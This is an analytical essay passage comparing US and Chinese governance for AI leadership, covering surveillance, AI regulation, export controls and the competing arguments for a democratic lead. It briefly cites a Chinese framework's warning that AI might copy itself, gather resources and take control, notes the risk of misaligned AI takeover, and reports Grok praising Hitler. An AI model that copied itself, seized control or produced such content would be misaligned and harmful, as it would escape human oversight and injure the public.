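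Chinese citizens can sue local officials, and some win, but no court can rule against the party leadership. In 2017 the president of China's highest court told judges to resist "judicial independence", which he considered a mistaken Western idea.

The party's reach into companies works in several ways:

- The Company Law requires firms to make room for a party organisation if their employees who are members form one.
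- State investors have taken stakes of 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which come with a say in how those subsidiaries are run.
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work.
- In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech.

The American government has moved a little in the same direction. In 2025 it bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a veto over some of the company's decisions. But American companies can still sue the government and win, and Jack Ma had no comparable option. Anthropic went to court over its dispute with the Pentagon.

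### What each government does with AI

In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. The app fed data into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and home visits and flagged people for investigation. Ordinary behaviour such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door could arouse suspicion. Some of the people flagged were detained. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that arbitrary detention in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the finding and describes its policy as counter-terrorism.

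The Xinjiang system was crude by the standards of 2026, and much of it relied on officials to type in what they saw. With better AI, the state would need fewer of those officials, which is the danger described in the previous section.

China also requires its AI companies to censor their models' output. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing their models, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is not supposed to answer.

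The United States has built some comparable tools, so far aimed mostly at foreigners. In April 2025, the immigration agency ICE hired the software company Palantir to build a system that helps it select and track people for deportation. In March, Axios had reported that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. A tool that finds foreigners by their opinions could find citizens the same way. Nord and colleagues also fear that a presidential memorandum of September 2025, which directs agencies against domestic groups with "anti-American" views, could be used to criminalise dissent.

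The two records differ most in what happens after a tool comes into use. American journalists found out about these systems quickly, and the people affected can sue. Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, which had more than 1,700 entries for 2024, though it leaves out intelligence work and military systems. Outsiders know about Xinjiang largely from leaked files, satellite images and people who have left. But American oversight is weakening. Inspectors general have been dismissed, the White House now decides which reporters may cover the president, and the Defense Department has told journalists to publish only "authorized" information.

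### How each government restrains AI companies

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. In China, providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. The South China Morning Post reported that rules on AI companions and other humanlike services took effect in July 2026.

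These rules restrain companies on behalf of the party as well as the public, but they do not restrain the leadership. The 2023 rules also do not apply to models that an organisation develops but does not offer to the public, which are the systems that matter most for a seizure of power.

The main restraint in the United States is a voluntary accord. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a responsible board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Five days after the signing, he put Jay Clayton,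 the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

A truly independent auditor could still find useful information, and a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment. But the accord offers little protection against entrenchment. An overseer without legal powers can do little about a company that ignores him, and an overseer the president can dismiss is unlikely to stop the president.

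Trump has made clear that he wants little restraint of any kind. Earlier that month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. On the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The checklist exists because the world cannot count on every president to be strong, smart and well-meaning.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers at these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. His order cannot overturn them by itself, since that would take a court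 ruling or an act of Congress.

Who chooses regional leaders is one of the clearest differences between the two systems. Freedom House counted 24 Democratic and 26 Republican state governors in the United States at the end of 2025, and the president appoints none of them. China's leadership chooses the people who run the provinces.

### Access to the strongest systems

American courts, legislators and opposition parties can buy the same public models as the White House. They cannot use the models that companies keep internal, and if an administration got early access to those, its opponents might not know. No American law requires companies to give Congress equal access.

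China does surprisingly well on one part of this criterion. Many of its best models are open-weight, and a user who runs one privately can remove much of the censorship. No American company has shared its strongest models as openly. The benefit within China is limited because the country lacks the opposition parties and independent courts that ought to have such systems. The leadership could also order Chinese companies to stop releasing models.

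### Do the leaders understand the risks?

Chinese officials have written bluntly about the risk of losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, nonbinding guidance issued in 2024 by a standards committee under China's internet regulator, warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traced how such concerns had spread from a few specialists to leading scientists and senior policy circles. He was less sure that they would change policy.

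The Communist Party has its own reason for caution, since it controls so much and would not want a technology it could not control. In published documents, Chinese officials call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". This includes political control as well as technical safety, and they rarely distinguish the two.

The White House plan "Winning the Race" is mainly about speed, but it also calls for research into how models work and how to control them, and for testing frontier models for national security threats. Neither the American plan nor the Chinese framework addresses the possibility that the government might use AI to stay in power. The two countries are closer on this criterion than on any other.

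### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Americans who want their country to develop AI faster often assume that China's leaders are racing towards superintelligence. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

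China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption and public services, and sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not set superintelligence as a goal. In an April 2025 address on AI to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and a strong emphasis on applications.

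This strategy would be sensible if Jeffrey Ding is right. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained more from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy than by inventing them first. He also thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than its research output suggests, which would explain why its leaders keep pushing for wider adoption.

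There is evidence on the other side. A Politburo statement of April 2023 called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render either as "artificial general intelligence" or as the more modest "general-purpose AI". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, found that many leading Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, and that the state supports other approaches, including ones modelled on the brain. Figures for chatbot spending leave out this work. Some company leaders are open about their ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence.

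The emphasis on applications might also reflect a shortage of chips. A government that cannot buy enough computing power to lead at the frontier has good reason to promote what it can do with less, and it might shift its emphasis if the shortage ended.

Published evidence suggests that China's leadership prioritises applying AI widely, while some companies and state-funded institutes aim for more advanced systems. A secret programme can't be ruled out, but training a frontier model takes so many chips that a very large programme would be difficult to hide. A more realistic worry is that the leadership could change its mind. It has enough control over Chinese companies to redirect them quickly, and an obvious American rush to build superintelligence would give it a reason to.

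### Promises and open decisions

When Britain and China agreed on the return of Hong Kong, China promised that the city would keep its way of life for 50 years after 1997. China imposed a national security law there in 2020, and Hong Kong now scores 0.14 on V-Dem's index. This is the most important case in which China's leaders had to choose between a written promise and their own control, and they chose control. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has not yet had to give up anything to keep that promise.

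American promises often last only as long as the government that made them. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. But emergency powers tend to last longer than the emergencies they were meant for. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year since. There are exceptions, such as the bulk collection of telephone records, which Congress ended in 2015 after Edward Snowden exposed it.

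Frequent changes of government make the United States an unreliable partner, but they also mean that the next president can reverse what this one has done. Chinese leaders sometimes reverse their own decisions. In December 2022, within weeks of street protests, they abandoned the strict Covid controls they had defended for almost three years, though nobody outside the leadership had the power to make them do so.

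China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. Two months later, an American official told the UN Security Council that his government rejected international control of AI. China's stated position would give other countries more of a say, but China is in second place and so has less to lose by sharing control.

### How they treat other countries

A government can allow freedom at home and still be dangerous to people abroad. The ratings hardly cover this danger, yet it matters most to the large majority of people, who are neither American nor Chinese.

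The United States has used force abroad far more often than China in recent decades. It invaded Iraq in 2003, and in January 2026 its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. A year earlier, Trump had refused to rule out force to obtain Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an ally. China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. However, it has not renounced force against Taiwan, and it has ignored a 2016 tribunal ruling against most of its claims in the South China Sea. China has also been much weaker than the United States for most of this period, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a large lead in AI.

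Both countries sell surveillance technology. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance equipment from Chinese companies and 32 with equipment from American ones. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of Freedom House findings, autocracies increasingly work together against civil society groups and election monitors, while the United States and EU members have turned away from funding democracy abroad.

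The American record still has one clear advantage, which is that dozens of countries have chosen to be allied with the United States for decades. Some have told American troops to leave, as France did in 1966, and were not invaded. China has few allies of any kind. But the American advantage depends partly on trust, which the United States weakens when it threatens an ally's territory.

### How large is the gap?

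V-Dem's scores support the view that the gap is large. Even its low estimate for the United States, 0.51, is almost half the scale above China's 0.04. Three more years like 2025 would close the gap, but one such year is extremely rare and four in a row is unlikely. The difference is also easy to observe. Trump's opponents govern 24 states, have filed hundreds of lawsuits against him and run for office against him, while nobody in China can do these things to Xi.

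American decline has also reversed before. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered to 0.79 by 2023. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated free in 2005, 76 have stayed free ever since. In Ekiert and Dasanaike's terms, the United States is eroding but has not reached the point where no regular procedure can undo the damage. China has long been past that point, and perhaps always was.

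The opposing case is that the safeguards that matter most when a leader acquires obedient AI have weakened in the United States faster than the average suggests. These safeguards are a legislature that questions the executive, officials who can refuse orders and inspectors who report abuse. According to Nord and colleagues, Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do as much damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India. Transformative AI might arrive while the safeguards are at their weakest, and a president who had it might avoid the usual correction at the polls.

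Another, weaker part of this case is the claim that China's cautious statements and binding rules on AI make the American government look careless by comparison. China's rules do restrain companies, and some are sensible, but they increase the Communist Party's control of the technology without giving anyone more power over the party.

The first case is much stronger on the level of democracy, and would be even if the ratings were far off. But the second case raises a concern about stability that the first can't fully rebut, because anyone who backs the United States is relying on elections and courts that have not been tested against a president with transformative AI. Someone who backs the American lead for the sake of those institutions therefore has a strong reason to help defend them too.

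| Criterion | United States | China | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people must agree | Partly: the president can send troops alone, but courts have stopped him | No: the army obeys the party and its chairman | Worse in both, after purges |
| Others can remove the leader | Yes: elections and a limit of two terms | No, short of a revolt within the party | US: ratings of the 2026 midterms due in 2027. China: worse since 2018 |
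| Outsiders can inspect | Mostly: press, courts and published lists of AI uses | Hardly at all | US: worse. China: little change |
| Rules forbid serving one faction | Partly: courts rule against the president, who usually complies | No: the party stands above the courts | US: worse. China: little change |
| Others have access to the strongest systems | Mostly, for public models | Open models, but no legal opposition to use them | Unclear in both |
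| Leaders understand the risks | Partly: plans ignore misuse by the government | Partly: plans ignore misuse by the party | More official attention in China |
| Leaders keep costly promises | Mixed: many lapse with a change of president | Poor: Hong Kong | US: worse. China: little change |
| Leaders leave large decisions open | Mostly: successors can reverse them | Rarely: only the leadership can reverse them | US: less certain. China: little change |

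## What is the case for helping democracies lead, and how strong is it?

People who want democracies to lead in AI usually rely on five premises:

1. Transformative AI will give decisive power to whichever country leads in it.
2. The leader will set the rules for how everyone else develops and uses AI.
3. Democracies would use that power better than autocracies.
4. Democracies can win a lead and hold it by acceptable means.
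5. No agreement with their rivals would do as well.

The argument depends on all of these premises. People have little reason to hurry if they doubt that AI will confer decisive power, or to compete if they think an agreement would work better.

### How the proposal developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since started an AI investment fund, put the case most bluntly. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence would decide the military balance and that "the United States must win". He wanted a lead of about two years, and much tighter security at AI companies because he thought Chinese spies could easily steal their methods. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he proposed, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs, in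 return for China accepting limits on dangerous uses of AI.

A few months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed what he called an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He described all this as his current guess.

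By May 2026 it was company policy. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company said that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, and that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. It asked the US government for three things:

- Tighter export controls, with more money to stop smuggling and an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres.
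- Action against distillation, including a law to make clear that copying American models through fraudulent accounts is illegal.
- Faster adoption of American AI, especially abroad.

In the company's other scenario, the US government does none of this. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic also dropped the idea that the race has an end, and describes an "ongoing contest" that neither side wins for good. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, by contrast, depends on a moment when everyone can see who has won.

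All three requests would help Anthropic's business by holding back competitors that sell similar models for less and bringing American companies more customers. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. When Amodei published an earlier essay, critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But Anthropic executive Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that since September 2025 the company had turned away customers anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips to China, has at least as strong an interest in opposing the controls, so neither company's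 claims are enough to establish whether the controls work.

### Would AI give its leader decisive power?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of how decisive a technological lead can be. The American-led coalition had a lead over Iraq that he compares to 20 or 30 years of progress, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

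The arithmetic works for the upper part of that range, since at ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. But the American lead at the end of 2026 was six to nine months, which would be worth five to seven and a half years at the same pace. Gaps of that size are common between modern armies. Aschenbrenner answers that AI might improve itself so fast that a few months separate human-level systems from far more capable ones. Cotra's worry about companies depends on the same acceleration, and nobody knows how large it would be.

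The Gulf War is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that superior weapons won so easily because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The United States later had a larger technological edge over the Taliban and lost. An invention also can't win a war until factories have produced it in quantity, and China has more factories than any other country.

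China also has several hundred nuclear warheads. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could neutralise them, using sensors to find the quietest submarines and millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground. Amodei is more cautious, saying in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) only that he is not sure the nuclear deterrent would hold. That uncertainty is enough to worry a government, but it would be a poor reason to attack, because an attacker who missed a few warheads could lose several cities.

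So the first premise is plausible for a lead of several years once AI does most research, but much less plausible for a lead of today's size.

### Would the leader set the rules?

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the control of nuclear weapons. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they didn't build the bomb, and backed the bargain with military power. He says this is the only approach shown to work.

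The history supports him only in part. The United States failed to get an agreement on nuclear weapons while it alone had them, from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries had the bomb. American power helped, since West Germany could more easily do without a bomb while the United States protected it. But American and Soviet diplomats drafted most of the treaty together, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

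Countries far from the frontier can make rules too. The European Union's AI Act binds American companies that do business there, although no European company is close to the lead. Anthropic itself concedes that having the best models would not be enough, because China could make up for weaker ones by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

A leader might also shape the world through the AI systems themselves. In Anthropic's good scenario, "democratic values" shape the most capable models. There is some evidence that a developer's country matters. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared models' descriptions of thousands of political figures and found that Chinese and Western models tended to give different assessments of them. But it also found differences among Western models, and between one model's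 answers in English and in Chinese.

A company's decisions can matter more than its nationality. In July 2025 Grok, a model from the American company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. Earlier that year Perplexity, another American company, retrained the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model to remove its censorship. The law is a more reliable difference between the countries, because China requires its companies to build the Communist Party's values into their models, while American companies can choose which values to build in, and some choose bad ones. If developers can't make a system adopt the values they intend, their nationality matters very little.

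### What could democracies do with a lead?

Amodei does not trust democracies with unlimited use of AI. His rule in *The Adolescence of Technology* is that they should use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it to four uses:

| Use of AI | At home | Against autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Never | Spying is acceptable, but some large-scale surveillance should count as a crime against humanity |
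| Mass propaganda | Never | Countering hostile propaganda and getting past censorship are acceptable |
| Fully autonomous weapons | No use against a country's own people | Acceptable for defence, with great caution and safeguards |
| Strategic planning | Acceptable with close oversight | Acceptable with close oversight |

Amodei proposes the ban on autonomous weapons at home in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He also suggests that a court or legal panel should be able to switch such weapons off, and that anyone facing government action should have AI as capable as the AI the government uses against them. His main fear is that too few people will have a "finger on the button". But he thinks democracies should outclass autocracies militarily and use their own intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside.

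These limits protect the citizens of democracies much better than they protect anyone else. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls for an international taboo on the worst abuses, but does not specify which offensive uses of autonomous weapons that taboo would cover.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, criticizes the division of governments into good and bad. It argues that the word "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and doesn't show that the government threatens others. It adds that, in practice, Amodei is giving more power to a single government, which has the world's deadliest armed forces and had just invaded another country.

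The first point is partly right, as the American record of using force abroad shows. Democracies rarely fight one another, but this protects only other democracies. Still, a government that nobody at home can stop is a riskier choice once it has much more power, whatever it did when it was weaker. Aschenbrenner's argument for the third premise is better than an appeal to any particular government's virtue. He says he does not know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it lets people discover and correct their mistakes. That argument holds only while courts, elections and the press can still correct mistakes, and the American ones fared badly in 2025.

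The article's second point is harder to answer. In Anthropic's good scenario, every frontier company is in the United States, so "democracies lead" would mean that one president and a few chief executives lead. Amodei proposes that coalition members share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs, but he doesn't propose giving allies a vote on how the US government uses its AI. Allies have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. But withholding the machines or the chips would take a long time to have an effect and would also hurt the ally that did it.

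Amodei would also require every member to have safeguards against AI-powered repression at home. By his own account, the United States lacks some of them, so the coalition's leading member would not yet qualify if the requirement were taken seriously. American agencies can still buy people's personal data in bulk and use it for surveillance, and he was still asking for the ban on autonomous weapons at home.

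He does acknowledge the general danger. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need even though it sometimes attacks them.

### Have export controls worked?

According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of advanced AI chips in 2022, then strengthened the chip rules in each of the next three years. But in July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. Phenomenal World (2025), an online magazine, quotes a letter in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called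 the change "a strategic misstep". If a lead depends on these controls, successive presidents must be willing to keep them.

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies short of chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. His statement is more credible because he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* blames a lack of capital as well as the controls, particularly among start-ups. China would probably have less computing power than the United States even if Nvidia could sell there freely.

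It is much harder to tell how far the controls have held back Chinese models. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months covers only years when the chip controls were in force, so it can't show what the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies have found ways round the rules. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people might hide $1 billion of such trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If the charges are true, this one case involved a quarter of the amount he thought would be hard to hide. CNAS, which wants strong controls, says smuggling has eroded the American lead.

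The most important gap was that American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance could therefore train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, the Financial Times reported. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented computing power addresses this gap. The rule is the first real test of Anthropic's programme, but the early signs of delay at Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed insiders.

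Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expects from computing power alone, if Chinese companies could learn nothing from American models. That would require stopping nearly all distillation. The upper figure would also require the gap in computing power to widen and to keep affecting models as much as it has in the past. Twelve months is therefore an optimistic target, and 24 months is even more optimistic.

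How much such a delay is worth depends on when transformative AI arrives. Amodei says that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years. If he is right, even a temporary shortage would last through that period. But if transformative AI arrives in 2045, the controls will have given China two decades of extra incentive to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that it still can't replicate the most complex parts of the supply chain. This is a fair answer to the charge that the controls created China's ambition, but we can't infer from it how far behind Chinese chipmakers will be in 2045.

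### Would a bid for dominance provoke an attack?

Aschenbrenner himself warns that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A country that sees its rival about to gain a permanent lead has limited time to stop it, and data centres are large, fragile targets that depend on a power supply. Taiwan makes the danger worse, because China claims the island and American AI depends on chips made there.

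He expects the offer of a deal to prevent this, because China would see that it could not win and would prefer noninterference to war. But the United States would have to keep its side of the deal after it had become strong enough to break it, and China would have no way to enforce it. James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is losing ground may attack early because its rival can't bind itself to behave well later.

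Advocates of a democratic lead disagree about whether to leave autocracies alone. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, while Amodei wants intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within and suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read both would be foolish to rely on the promise. And if the United States did keep it, the Communist Party could go on using AI to repress people in China, who Amodei thinks are the most likely to suffer.

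There are two good replies to the provocation argument. China had a national plan for AI in 2017, well before the main chip controls, so it would compete anyway. And an attack on American data centres would risk nuclear war, which is a strong deterrent as long as both sides can still retaliate. In 2025, China responded to American trade and technology measures by restricting its exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, which was costly for American manufacturers but killed nobody.

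Chip controls have been in place since 2022 without a war, so China seems to tolerate a moderate American lead. The risk of war comes mainly from an attempt to win a lead so large that China's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. To avoid an attack, the American government would have to convince China that it was not seeking such a lead, even though some prominent Americans say it should seek one.

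### Could anyone control what the race produces?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, thinks it makes no difference which country wins. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either finishes. He considers AI a suicide race because he expects companies to build systems that match people at nearly all mental work before learning how to control them. He argues that if a Western coalition scales up quickly, China will do the same and both will cut corners on safety. His objection would hold even if the entente's supporters were right about democracy.

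Tegmark instead proposes "tool AI", systems that people can control and that do specific jobs. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. A company would have to give quantitative evidence that it could control a more general system before releasing it. For the most dangerous systems, it would have to give that evidence before development.

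He is too sure about China's reaction. China's published plans focus more on applications than on superintelligence, so an American rush would make a Chinese one more likely but not certain. His remedy also depends on both governments sharing his fears. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see no benefit in waiting, and the other might then feel it had to rush too. But his central point is hard to dismiss, because the evidence that developers can keep such systems under control is not strong.

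One reader who replied to Tegmark thought his real disagreement with Amodei was about which danger is greater, losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule. The reader said Amodei puts the chance of losing control at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. The guess may be wrong, but it would explain why Tegmark and Amodei recommend opposite things even though both fear AI.

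Suppose, for illustration, that racing would cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 30% to 15% but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 20%. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would narrowly favour racing, while someone who thought losing control was twice as bad would oppose it. Aschenbrenner would add that a leader two years ahead could slow down for safety and still be ahead, so a successful race might not raise the risk of losing control at all, provided the leader chose to slow down.

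### Would an agreement do as well?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty on AI safety "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He thinks a pause in AI would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where a country that secretly restarted its programme could soon overpower the others. If a few months' lead is decisive, the temptation to cheat would be too great for any agreement to last.

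This is a serious argument, but it assumes that a country could cheat for months without anyone noticing. Frontier training takes many chips, and the few suppliers that make export controls possible could also help inspectors count those chips. Aschenbrenner's plan also ends in an agreement, so he and the people who want to negotiate now disagree mostly about whether the United States should be far ahead first.

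Chinese officials and state media answered that question in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay on the 12th calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to close two ways around such controls, smuggling and the remote use of data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

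The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day. Its editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI development before negotiating a slowdown, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the editorial's warning that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry rejected American complaints about distillation, calling it common practice, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

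The Global Times has an obvious interest in ending the controls, and it has no evidence for a hidden agenda. But its criticism hardly depends on one, because its account of the order of events is fair. Amodei's 2024 essay proposed gaining the advantage first and bargaining afterwards, and Anthropic says talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the difficulty more neutrally when she asked, in comments to the Los Angeles Times, what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's computing power.

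The entente's supporters could answer that China has little reason to accept limits while it believes it can catch up, and that a country with few chips has less to give up by stopping. They may be right, but a country in second place may also see a slowdown as a way to keep it there permanently, especially when the leader proposes to keep the best chips for itself. The September exchange fits that reading better, though governments often publicly reject terms they would accept in private.

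### An ambitious version and a modest one

The more decisive AI is, the more it matters that democracies lead, but the more dangerous competition becomes. China would have more reason to prevent a democratic lead and less reason to believe American promises.

In the ambitious version of the case, a coalition of democracies gains overwhelming superiority and then reaches a settlement on its own terms. This requires a lead about two or three times the present one, a rival that stays calm as it falls behind, and developers who can control the systems they build in a hurry. None of these is impossible, but relying on all three is a large gamble.

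A more modest version of the case is that democracies should stay ahead and refuse to sell China the means of overtaking them. It depends on two beliefs. The first is that a frontier led by the Communist Party would be worse than the present one, which the comparison of the two governments supports. The second is that chip controls delay China without doing too much harm, which is likely though not proven. This version doesn't require anyone to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, and it gives American companies no reason to build faster. Amodei's original strategy combined "scaling quickly" with keeping chips from adversaries, but a government can withhold chips without scaling quickly. Tegmark's objection is hardest to answer when applied to scaling quickly, because that probably speeds up both contenders, whereas withholding chips slows China.

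## Does being ahead make a leader more careful?

Backing a preferred country or company makes it more likely to lead. But if that also makes everyone hurry, it raises the risk of a catastrophe, after which it would hardly matter who had been ahead. Advocates of a large lead think it would reduce this risk, because only a contender that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

### How much extra risk is a better leader worth?

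Call the contenders A and B. A rough formula for the trade-off is:

Value of the future = (1 − r) × [q × V_A + (1 − q) × V_B]

Here r is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, such as misaligned AI taking over. If no such catastrophe happens, A leads with probability q and B leads with probability 1 − q. V_A is how good the future would be if A leads, and V_B is how good it would be if B leads.

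Suppose that the future is worth 1 if A leads, that A has a 70% chance of leading, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Some form of backing then raises A's chance to 80%. How much could this backing add to the risk of catastrophe before it did more harm than good? The answer depends heavily on how bad it would be if B led:

| Value of the future if B leads | Added risk that cancels the gain |
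|---|---|
| −1 (worse than catastrophe) | 30 percentage points |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points |

If V_B is 0.5, for example, the future is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 without the backing. The backing raises the figure in brackets from 0.85 to 0.9, but if the risk of catastrophe also rises from 10% to 15%, the future is worth 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, the same as without the backing.

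Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be about as bad as extinction can therefore accept a lot of extra danger to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be only slightly worse than an American lead should accept almost none. The top row is for people who consider some kinds of permanent tyranny worse than extinction.

A choice between two American companies probably belongs in the bottom row, because few people believe the future would be worth half as much if OpenAI led instead of Anthropic, or the other way round. So the case for backing one of them has to rest mainly on r, which means arguing that the company is less likely to cause a catastrophe or would make its rivals less likely to cause one.

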